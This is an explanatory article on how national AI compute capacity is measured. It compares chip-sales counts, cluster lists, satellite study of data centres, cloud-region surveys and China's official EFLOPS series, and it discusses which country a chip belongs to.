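# Measuring national AI compute capacity for governance

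## What is AI compute capacity, and who needs to measure it?

AI compute capacity is the computing power available to build and run artificial intelligence systems. These systems learn from data by doing huge amounts of arithmetic, mostly on specialised processors called AI chips, which a few companies design and data centres house by the thousand. Governments subsidise these chips, restrict their export, and want to know how many their own country and its rivals hold. Officials and analysts usually measure a country's capacity by adding up the peak speeds of its AI chips.

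The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, defines national AI compute capacity more broadly. In *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), it includes all the resources that can support the development and use of AI towards national policy goals, such as software, storage and networks as well as chips. The OECD acknowledges that nobody has defined a single unit for all these resources, so in practice people measure chips and their speed, for which manufacturers publish specifications.

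### What an AI chip does

An AI model is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers called weights. To get an answer from it, a computer multiplies the input by those weights and adds up the products, many times over. To train it, the computer runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights, and repeats this until the error is small. An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100, which is a graphics processing unit (GPU), or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Its advantage is parallel work. The *Compute evidence annex* (2025) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sets the 5,120 cores of an older Nvidia GPU against the 28 of a high-end Intel server processor, and puts the gain in speed at up to a hundredfold. (A GPU core is a much simpler thing than an Intel core, so the counts exaggerate the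 gap.)

One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A count of FLOP is an amount of work, like kilometres driven. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, like speed, and an EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. DSIT uses "exaFLOPs" both for the work of training a large model (100,000 exaFLOPs, or 10^23 operations) and for the computing that British companies will need in 2030 (12,000 exaFLOPs, on 6.1 gigawatts of power), though the second figure only makes sense as a rate.

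Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64), but AI work needs far fewer. According to DSIT, developers prefer FP16 or FP32 for training, where accuracy matters most, and often choose FP8 or FP4 for running a finished model. Halving the bits roughly doubles the rate. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 and about twice that in FP8. Nvidia's headline figure doubles the FP8 rate again by assuming that the chip can skip many numbers because they are zeros. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial website, converts H100s at that top rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second. A chip speed quoted without its format can therefore be off by a factor of four.

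Analysts often add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak operation rate by that of an Nvidia H100. The research group Epoch AI uses this unit to estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A chip's peak rate is the speed it would reach if data always arrived on time. The data comes from the chip's own memory, and if the memory bandwidth is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle. Memory size also limits the work. DSIT describes RETFound, a model for diagnosing eye disease. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained it on 1.6 million retinal images, using 8 to 16 Nvidia A100 chips for a month. To fit the resources they had, they shrank the images from 1000 × 1000 pixels to 128 × 128 and used smaller batches, which slowed training.

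The largest models need thousands of chips at once, and those chips must constantly exchange partial results through fast links, called the interconnect. A group of chips linked closely enough to work on one job is a cluster. Adding up a country's chips can be misleading because, as the OECD notes, one job cannot run across several supercomputers. Ten machines with the combined speed of one large machine are therefore not equivalent to it.

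Training and inference need different kinds of compute capacity. A developer trains a model a few times, and each run needs one large cluster. Inference, which means running the model for users, takes little compute per request but happens repeatedly, and the OECD expects it to use more compute than training over a model's life. The consultancy McKinsey, working for DSIT, projects that inference will grow from 16% of British compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. Inference can run across many smaller sites, but these often need to be near users to respond quickly, whereas training can happen on another continent.

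### From a stock of chips to an amount of work

A stock of chips and the work it does in a month are different quantities, and getting from one to the other takes only multiplication:

total operations = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak operations that a running job achieves. Take 1,000 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each in FP16. That rate agrees with published systems: AIST's *ABCI 3.0*, a description of a Japanese research supercomputer, lists 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and 6.22 EFLOPS in all. The 1,000 chips together have a peak of 10^18 operations per second, or 1 EFLOPS. Assume a utilisation of 40%, a figure picked only for illustration. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so:

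1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

If the chips are idle for a quarter of the month, the result falls to about 0.78 × 10^24, but the stock is still 1 EFLOPS.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The cluster in the example, running continuously, would take about nine and a half months to perform that many. A cluster ten times as large would take about 29 days.

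### Four decisions that call for a number

Governments focus on compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, while chips are physical objects and a small number of firms control key steps in making them. They also cite compute's "quantifiability", writing that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is reasonable for one chip or one training run, since the sum above needed four inputs. It is much less obvious for a country, where somebody has to find the chips, decide how to add different types together, and guess how heavily they are used. Which of these steps matters most depends on how the figure will be used.

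A treaty could limit how much AI compute each member state holds. No treaty does this yet, but the idea has been proposed repeatedly. Each state would need to be able to check the others' totals, and some states may have reason to hide chips. Finding every cluster would therefore matter more than measuring each one precisely, because a secret cluster does more harm to the agreement than a 10% error in the speed of the known ones. Negotiators would also have to agree on how to convert between makes of chip, and a rate that overvalues Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, or the reverse, would favour one side. Utilisation matters less because a state can raise it after signing, so peak speed is a sensible upper bound.

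The mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss include an international registry of AI chips, which would help with counting them, and a "compute cap", a physical limit on networking between chips. This cap would restrict the size of a cluster but not the national total, so it may be closer to what states want if they mainly fear very large training runs.

A government that makes or controls chips may set an **export quota** limiting how many go to a given country, as the United States planned to do under a rule of January 2025 that it dropped that May. Licensing officials have to apply the measure at the time of sale, before the chips are in use, so they can only use the specifications on the data sheet. They also need a measure they can add up across sellers and over several years. They don't need to know how well the buyers will use the chips. However, sellers have a strong incentive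 to design chips that score low on the official measure and still work well. The running total of exports is also a poor guide to what the country holds, because it leaves out chips made there or smuggled in and still counts chips that have been scrapped.

**A legal threshold on training** applies to the work, in FLOP, done to train one model. A regulator can use it without any national figure, because the developer counts the operations in its own run. The national figure is useful earlier, when the regulator wants to know how many developers could cross the threshold and how many staff it will take to supervise them. But the total is of little use for this unless the regulator also knows how the chips are divided into clusters. Under the worked example's assumptions, a million H100s in 100 clusters of 10,000 would let 100 developers each pass 10^25 operations within a month. If the same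 chips were in clusters of 100, each cluster would need about eight years.

A ministry deciding how much compute to build under a national investment plan needs to know the gap between what the country's researchers and companies can get and what they will need. Many ministries are making this decision now. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classes 59% of government-backed AI projects as infrastructure and counts more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

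In Britain's plan, DSIT measures capacity in gigawatts of power for computing equipment, at roughly one million high-end GPUs per gigawatt. McKinsey's model projects a supply of 3.3 gigawatts in 2030 against demand of 5.1 to 8.5, a gap of up to about 5 gigawatts. DSIT calls the analysis preliminary, and the figures include ordinary computing, which made up about two thirds of demand in 2024. Each generation of chips also provides more computing power per gigawatt. Gigawatts suit planners who have to arrange grid connections and buildings, but would be useless for a treaty.

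Even a correct estimate of the compute gap in gigawatts would not show who has access to compute. DSIT reports that a publicly funded GPU cluster for British researchers was oversubscribed by 350% in one year. A university cannot use the chips in a nearby commercial data centre if it cannot afford to rent them.

### The OECD's finding of 2023

The OECD came to the subject through national AI strategies, which many countries had written without checking whether they had the machines to carry them out. In its blueprint of June 2023, the OECD said that no country had "sufficient data" on its national AI compute capacity, or a targeted plan for it. (The OECD's web summary makes the claim stronger in one place by dropping the word "sufficient".)

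AI compute is hard to measure partly because a few companies dominate the market and may regard figures on supply and demand as trade secrets. The same data centre can also run AI one day and weather models the next. Many owners do not track their AI compute either. In an OECD survey of people with knowledge of the field, only 27% of the 118 who completed it said they regularly measured their AI compute. The share is presumably lower among organisations in general.

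The best public substitute at the time was the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers to which owners contribute voluntarily. When the OECD used the list to compare countries, the ranking depended on whether it counted machines or added up their speed. In November 2022 China had 32% of the machines and the United States 25%, but by total measured speed the United States had 44%, Japan 13% and China 11%. Neither ranking measures AI capacity well, because the list is based on how fast machines solve linear equations and does not separate out those suited to AI work.

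The blueprint tells policy makers to ask how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others. It then sorts the matter under three headings:

- *Capacity* covers the availability and use of compute, now and in the future.
- *Effectiveness* covers whether people can put it to work: skills, laws, research, and the cost and terms of access.
- *Resilience* covers security, sovereignty (whose laws apply to the machines, and who owns them), supply chains and environmental sustainability.

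The OECD blueprint lists dozens of questions under its headings but gives no formula for combining the answers, so it is more a checklist than a measure. It is still a useful corrective to adding up peak chip speeds, which covers only part of the first heading. The OECD also distinguishes "scaling up", which means building a few large systems to train the most complex models, from "scaling out", which means building many small ones. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out, with small clusters in a number of universities. Judged by a single total, such a policy would look like a failure even if it did exactly what the government wanted.

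### Who publishes a national total now

China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to the news report *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. No other government appears to publish a comparable figure, though several come close to doing so.

Britain's gigawatt estimate, which puts AI at roughly 0.5 GW in 2025, comes from a model, not a count. The UK government measures its public research computers in operations per second and wants them to reach 420 "AI exaFLOP" by 2030, but they are a small part of the country's compute. Japan's economy ministry, METI, aims for 60 EFLOPS of AI compute in the country by fiscal 2027, but there is no matching national total. In May and June 2026 the science ministry, MEXT, surveyed 933 universities and research institutes, but no private companies, about the computers they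 share with other users. About 57% replied (*「AI for Scienceを支える共用計算資源に関する整備計画等のアンケート調査」について*, 2026).

South Korea measures its AI compute capacity by counting GPUs. A government paper, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), cites an official survey that found about 2,000 H100s nationwide in 2023 and compares this with an outside estimate of 150,000 each for Meta and Microsoft. The national goals are also GPU counts, 50,000 by 2028 and 200,000 by 2030 (Financial News, 2025). A GPU count is easy to understand, but it treats a 2022 chip as equal to a 2028 chip that may be many times faster.

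The OECD has meanwhile tried to fill the gap by looking at what cloud companies offer for rent. Its 2023 pilot study, described in *The geography of AI compute*, found 187 cloud regions (areas where a provider runs data centres) in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The current version queries the providers' systems automatically and grades each location by the best chip on offer there. The providers do not disclose how many chips they have, so a site with a handful of H100s gets the same grade as a site with 50,000.

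## How are national totals produced today?

China's industry ministry can ask data centres what they hold. Everyone else who estimates a country's AI compute relies on public evidence. Chip sales appear in the seller's accounts, and later evidence may include customs records, a press release about a new cluster, cooling towers on a data centre's roof, or a cloud company's catalogue. Analysts have built counting methods on almost all of these sources. Their results differ partly because the methods count chips at different stages. For example, a chip sold in March may not run until July.

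### Counting chips sold

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, covers AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, and it leaves out smaller designers.

AI chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, but Nvidia reports its revenue from them. Epoch AI combines that revenue with analysts' and journalists' reports of prices and of which models were selling. The basic method is to divide revenue by price. For example, a hypothetical company that earned $3 billion from a chip priced at $30,000 sold 100,000 of them. If the true price was $25,000, it sold 120,000, so an error in the price causes an error in the count. Nvidia has also disclosed shipments of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and of their successor, Blackwell. Epoch AI can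 check its results against these disclosures.

The other companies' chips are harder to count. Google long kept its TPUs for itself, so there were no outside sales to track, and Epoch AI estimates their number partly from the accounts of Broadcom, which produces them. The database's estimates are weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. Known data centres give a minimum number, and any estimate above that relies on indirect evidence.

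Epoch AI then converts the counts to H100e, using peak FP8 rates because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100e.

Most of the estimates carry a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. It usually extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 million chips has a range of roughly 670,000 to 1.5 million. The interval covers uncertainty about sales but not choices of definition, such as Epoch AI's decision not to subtract scrapped chips from the total.

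The database also starts late, in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. The missing earlier sales have a limited effect on the totals, because if the stock grows 2.5 times a year, chips from the last two years make up 84% of everything ever sold.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e in early 2026. Those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, published in April 2026, puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

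Both figures are already old. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, a stock of 20 million would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, though this is only an extrapolation.

Deriving a national total from a world total requires dividing up the chips. Epoch AI divides them among the large American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI, and a single group for all buyers in mainland China. It uses company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centres. On this basis, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

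Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes another method, which the group added in October 2026. It uses customs records to track where chips end up instead of who owns them. By that measure, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

### Listing known clusters

Sales figures don't show whether a company's chips sit together in a cluster large enough to train a big model. To find out, researchers have to look for the clusters.

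*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI, and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI system at the time. That threshold rises every year, so a cluster that qualified in 2020 might not qualify if it were built now.

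The search was largely automatic:

- The team ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI Supercomputer" and "H100 Cluster" over successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025.
- A language model, GPT-4o, read the resulting 20,000 or so websites and picked out the names of clusters, which gave about 2,500 candidates after the team removed duplicates.
- An AI search service, Perplexity, looked for details of each one, and a member of staff checked more than 500 important entries by hand.

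The researchers also drew on the Top500 list and on company announcements. Their dataset had 825 entries, and they used 470 to compare countries and sectors. The rest were too small, possible duplicates, not yet running, too uncertain, or not clearly a single cluster. For each system, they multiplied the number of chips by the chip's advertised peak rate, mostly in FP16.

The United States had about 75% of the total performance in this sample and China 15%. But the team compared the sample with estimates of chip production and found that it contains only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is also very uneven. The sample includes 20 to 37% of all H100s, less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It includes 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon's cloud division's, and none of Apple's.

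Pilz and colleagues nevertheless consider the overall distribution broadly representative. That depends on the list covering both countries about equally well, and they estimate its coverage of China at 10 to 20% too, using a Chinese total from the market research firm IDC. In the sample, the United States has five times as much capacity as China. If the list covered 20% of American capacity and only 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 2.5 to 1, and if those rates were reversed, it would be 10 to 1. Neither extreme is likely, but the 75% and 15% shares are far less precise than they look.

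China is the hardest country to cover. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems there, but the team removed the description of their methods from the published paper because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had since been redacted or replaced with malware. When the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's version of the data in a comparison running to July 2025, its staff labelled the Chinese numbers lower-bound estimates.

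Researchers have since moved from listing clusters to listing the data centers that house them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a directory of sites, covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026 with only 86 entries. That is much more than the earlier 10–20%, because AI compute is so concentrated that a few dozen giant sites now account for more of it than hundreds of ordinary ones.

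### Studying one site from above

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of its heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment on the roof gives a rough idea of how much computing a building can support.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but satellite images show few cooling towers in the North zone. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone probably holds no powerful AI chips and excluded it. From the number and size of the cooling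 units on four finished buildings in the other two zones, they estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts for computing equipment.

They then had to work out whether the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite takes the picture. The site's entry in the directory, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), lists these signs building by building, along with cars parked outside one building. Three buildings were running by 18 August 2026. The fourth still needed its servers, and Epoch AI expects it to start in late December.

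A running building can also have empty racks, so Epoch AI multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in the area that hold equipment. This lowers the total for all four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, of which the three running buildings account for 170.

A site's power capacity alone isn't enough to identify its chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the mix of chips it was selling about four months before the building opened, based on Epoch AI's sales database. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting each 910C as about 0.76 H100e, they put the site's total at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

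The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, a wider range than most of the sales estimates have. Errors in the cooling capacity, the share of filled racks, the choice of chip and the chip's performance can add up. Cottier and Bye checked the estimate against Huawei's sales and found that Horinger would hold about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which is believable. However, the check would only catch a large error, and it uses the same sales database as the estimate.

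Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Across the interval for Horinger's capacity, the share ranges from about 3% to 12%, so the gap is large despite the uncertainty.

But we can learn little about a country's total from one site. In June 2026, when two of the buildings were running, Horinger had about 41,000 H100e, or roughly 41 EFLOPS in FP16. This was less than 2% of the total the Chinese government announced for that month. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so most of China's reported compute must be in smaller sites or in sites they missed.

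### Sorting countries by what their clouds offer

The OECD takes the more modest approach of counting cloud regions and sorting countries into categories, using public information about which AI chips each region offers. Its 2025 working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, describes the method.

Sorting countries into categories gives no quantity, and so no error range, but the categories can still mislead. In the OECD's current grading, Nvidia's A100 from 2020 is in the same top tier as the B300, which is many times faster. A single new cloud region could also move a country up a category.

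The method also misses any compute that isn't for rent through the major public clouds. Meta, which is not a major cloud company, holds a large share of the world's AI compute, and almost none of it would appear. The automated version doesn't yet cover Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave. The method does show whether a company or university can rent suitable chips located in its own country, which neither sales data nor satellite images show.

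### China's official series

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announces China's total at press conferences, most recently on 20 July, when it gave 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, does some of the work. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on AI computing infrastructure, gives 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025 and cites the academy's own index as the source.

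Both figures are in FP16, and they are consistent with the 177% growth rate that Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported with the later figure. The figures in between were 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and 1,882 in March 2026. The government's target for 2030 is 9,800.

The total doubled in the second half of 2025, then rose by only 37% in the first half of 2026. Either data centres doubled their AI capacity in six months, or the ministry started counting more of them. The announcements don't give the number of facilities covered by each total, so an outsider can't tell which.

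#### What the ministry checks

According to Xinhua, the ministry is building an automated system to monitor computing capacity nationwide through an online platform. This would be a better basis for national totals than forms filled in by data-centre owners. However, Xinhua does not say which facilities are connected or whether anyone inspects them, and it reports no error range, list of sites or outside audit.

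The account cites no standard for how a facility should count its operations per second, apart from the label FP16. Xie Cun, the official who presented the figures, said the ministry would promote standards for assessing and pricing computing services. Those standards could eventually help, but they are not rules for counting chips.

Local totals are even less rigorous. CAICT's report gives more than 33 EFLOPS for Beijing, 100 for Shanghai and over 62 for Shenzhen. The figures come from three different local sources, and Shenzhen's includes centres that were still under construction, so adding up such figures would not give a national total.

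The English version of the announcement is also less precise than the Chinese. Xinhua reported that 71.4% of the country's rack space held equipment (上架率). CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) translates this term as "rack utilization rate", which a reader could easily mistake for a measure of how heavily the chips are used, and it omits the label FP16.

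#### Two totals for the end of 2024

Two very different figures exist for China's AI compute at the end of 2024. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reports the ministry's figure of 90 EFLOPS for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute, out of 280 EFLOPS for computing of all kinds. IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, put China's AI compute at 725.3 EFLOPS, about eight times as much, according to a news report by Gu.

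Number formats explain part of the gap. China Daily doesn't state the format of its 90 EFLOPS figure, but Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, notes that the government's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS was in FP32. China Daily compares the 280 EFLOPS directly with that target, so the 90 is almost certainly in FP32 too. Gu's report doesn't state the format of IDC's figure, but Pilz and colleagues treat it as FP16. With the usual doubling between formats, 90 EFLOPS in FP32 would be about 180 in FP16, which still leaves a fourfold gap.

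However, the doubling rule may be wrong here. It works for the parts of an AI chip that multiply large tables of numbers, but Nvidia's specifications for the H100 also list an ordinary FP32 rate of about 67 trillion operations per second, only a fifteenth of its FP16 rate. If Chinese data centres reported that ordinary rate, 90 EFLOPS of FP32 could correspond to as much as 1,350 EFLOPS of FP16, and the gap would disappear or even reverse. The true conversion depends on the mix of chips and on which FP32 rate the data centres reported.

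CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* states that its AI compute figures are converted to FP32, but the formulas in its appendix contain no conversion factor.

The white paper is more helpful on coverage because it gives two totals for China at the end of 2021. The first, 140 EFLOPS, is the computing power of data centres and AI computing centres. The second, 202 EFLOPS, is based on sales. CAICT multiplied the number of servers shipped in each of the last six years by the average computing power of a server sold that year, summed the results, and added supercomputers. The shipment data came from the market research firms IDC and Gartner. The second total is larger because it includes servers outside the data centres that the first covers.

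The ministry's 280 EFLOPS for 2024 looks like a continuation of the data-centre total, because the sales total was growing by 50% a year and at that rate would have passed 280 by the end of 2022. IDC, whose business is tracking shipments, presumably counts something closer to sales. But in 2021 the sales total was only 1.4 times the data-centre total. Together with a doubling for the number format, that explains about a threefold difference, not the full eightfold one. The rest must come from a larger format effect, or from a wider gap between the two kinds of total for AI servers than for servers in general. The published sources don't show how much each contributes.

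The ministry's older and newer figures clearly do not form a continuous series. Going from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 788 in June 2025 would mean almost ninefold growth in six months, while IDC expected 43% for the whole of 2025. The newer figure is in line with IDC's forecast, which rose from 725 to 1,037 EFLOPS over the year. The official series therefore seems to have moved to something like IDC's basis, and a chart joining the old and new figures would mostly show that change of definition.

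### Sold, installed or switched on

The table gives the moment at which a chip enters each count, and whether somebody else could redo the work.

| Method | When a chip enters the count | Could another team repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | On delivery to the buyer | Mostly, though some of the evidence is private |
| Lists of clusters | Usually when the first report of the cluster appears | Yes, except for China |
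| Satellite study of a site | When the building shows signs of running | Yes, with money for images |
| Cloud regions | When a provider offers that type of chip | Yes, easily |
| China's official series | Apparently on installation in a data centre | No |

The delay between delivery and use can matter when the stock is growing fast. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year and chips take four months to go from sale to service, as Cottier and Bye assumed for Huawei, about a quarter of the chips ever sold are not running yet. Totals of chips sold and chips running could therefore differ by a quarter even if both were accurate.

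Even the methods that look for running machines give incomplete evidence of when systems start and how their chips are used. Pilz and colleagues usually had to treat the date of a cluster's first public report as its start date, although owners may announce a system before it is available or months afterward. Moving fans show that a building is producing heat, but not whether its chips are training a model, serving users or idle.

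Anyone can reuse Epoch AI's sales data for free, and Cottier and Bye published the spreadsheet behind their Horinger estimate. The ownership figures are harder to reproduce. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies heavily on the public part of industry analysts' research, and Epoch AI warns that it is no substitute for the full, paid version.

The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes a separate estimate in H100e, using Epoch AI's definition of the unit. Agreement between this estimate and Epoch AI's would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both convert chips in the same way and a flaw in the unit would affect both.

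Outside teams can't rerun the Chinese government's count, but they could test part of it. The ministry says that 52 facilities in China have more than 10,000 AI chips each, and sites of that size should be visible from above. If each held 10,000 Ascend 910C chips, they would provide about 400 EFLOPS in FP16, less than a fifth of the official total. Many are surely bigger. A serious check would have to estimate each site's size and find the smaller sites that make up the rest.

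## Which compute belongs to a country?

Even a perfect count of the chips in China's data centres would leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Whether it should include them depends on what "China's compute" means. Analysts use the phrase in three ways:

- *Location*: chips that stand on the country's territory, whoever owns them.
- *Ownership*: chips that belong to the country's companies and public bodies, wherever the chips stand.
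- *Use*: chips on which the country's developers run their work, whoever owns them and wherever they stand.

For a university supercomputer, all three usually give the same answer, but they differ when companies build abroad or rent out what they own. The same split exists in the rest of the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. It links Vietnamese companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link alone gives a government control.

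### One cluster, three countries

Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor. Under the usual cloud arrangement, Oracle would own the chips and ByteDance would rent them.

A count by location assigns the chips in Johor to Malaysia. Epoch AI's ownership database assigns rented compute to the cloud company, in this case Oracle, so the chips count toward the US total. ChinaTalk includes the cluster in its estimate of China's compute because ByteDance can use it. Each choice is defensible, but adding the three national totals from these sources would count the same chips three times.

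Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, so a chip's owner, middleman and user may be in three different countries, and the chip itself in a fourth. Someone else often owns the building. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that one company leases about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity.

Use is the hardest of the three to count because it changes with every contract. A chip can work for a Chinese developer in the morning and an American one in the afternoon. Counting hours of use would split the chip between the two countries, while counting access, meaning the chips that a country's developers could rent, would credit it in full to both. ChinaTalk's estimate is closer to a count of access, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that American customers could presumably use some of the same chips.

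Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) attempts to estimate compute use directly, and its estimates show that use can differ greatly from ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Google owns more AI compute than anyone, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, cannot use a large part of it because Google rents that part out or needs it for other products. The database so far covers only five large American developers, so it has no comparable figure for China.

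### How statistical offices would decide

Statistical offices have long had to decide which country a leased aircraft or a foreign-owned factory belongs to. Their rules are in the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for measuring economies. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the current version in March 2025.

The SNA assigns companies to countries by **residence**. A company is resident in the economy where it has its main economic interest, which usually means where it has operated, or intends to operate, for at least a year. The nationality of its shareholders makes no difference, so if Oracle runs the Johor cluster through a Malaysian subsidiary, that subsidiary counts as a Malaysian company.

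The System of National Accounts (SNA) assigns equipment to its **economic owner**, the party that bears the risks of an asset and has the right to the benefits of using it, even if somebody else holds the legal title. When a builder rents a van for a week, the rental firm remains the economic owner, and the arrangement is an operating lease. When an airline leases a plane for nearly all of its working life and takes on almost all the risks, the arrangement is a financial lease, and the accounts treat the plane as if the airline had bought it with a loan.

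Ordinary cloud rental is like the van. The customer buys a service, and the chips stay on the provider's books. The Johor chips would therefore be part of Malaysia's capital stock, and ByteDance's payments would be Malaysian exports of services. A contract that reserved the whole cluster for most of the chips' useful life, and left ByteDance with the loss if they became obsolete early, would be more like the plane. ByteDance would then be the economic owner, and the country the chips are assigned to would depend on which ByteDance company had signed the contract.

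For data centres, the SNA usually gives results close to counting by location, since running one for years normally requires a resident company. The SNA also counts each chip only once, so national totals could add up to the world total. But these totals don't show foreign control, which statisticians track separately by grouping foreign-controlled companies together or by sorting affiliates by the parent's country.

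Epoch AI's ownership figures resemble the statistics on affiliates, but Epoch assigns owners informally. For example, it credits xAI with data centres that outside investors partly own, and it advises against using its figures to value a company's assets. Its ownership database does not include location.

### China at the end of 2025

China's official total for the end of 2025 comes from the National Data Administration. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives it as 1.59 million PFLOPS, which is 1,590 EFLOPS, without stating the number format. The official figures for June 2025 and June 2026 are both in FP16, so this one almost certainly is too. At an H100's FP16 rate, it converts as follows:

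1,590 × 10^18 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

If the figure were in FP8, the answer would be half as large.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, which comes to a little over 1 million H100e. Aqib Zakaria, writing for ChinaTalk, arrived at 2.8 million by adding up separate parts. Putting those parts in order shows where the three figures diverge.

| Chips added | H100e | Running total |
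|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 0.46 million |
| Made by Huawei | 701,000 | 1.16 million |
| Made by other Chinese companies | 204,000 | 1.36 million |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 1.82 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million |

The sum through the second row covers roughly what Epoch AI counts as Chinese-owned, because Epoch's figure includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled ones. The sum through the fourth row covers every chip in China and is the number to compare with the official 1.6 million. The last row converts that sum into a measure of use.

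So most of the gap between 1 million and 2.8 million comes from different definitions. The two figures for chips located in China are much closer, with the official one about an eighth lower. The delay between sale and installation could explain that difference, since a lag of six or seven weeks would be enough at the official growth rate of 177% a year. The figures may also cover different chips, since the government may include old or small chips that Zakaria ignores, and Zakaria does not subtract chips that have burned out.

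China's official figure is more than 50% above IDC's forecast for the same date. IDC may have missed smuggled chips, or its forecast may simply have been too low. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) cites the industry ministry for 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, for more than 2,450 a month later. That is 12% growth in a month, compared with an average of about 5% a month over the previous six months. The two agencies may not be counting the same facilities.

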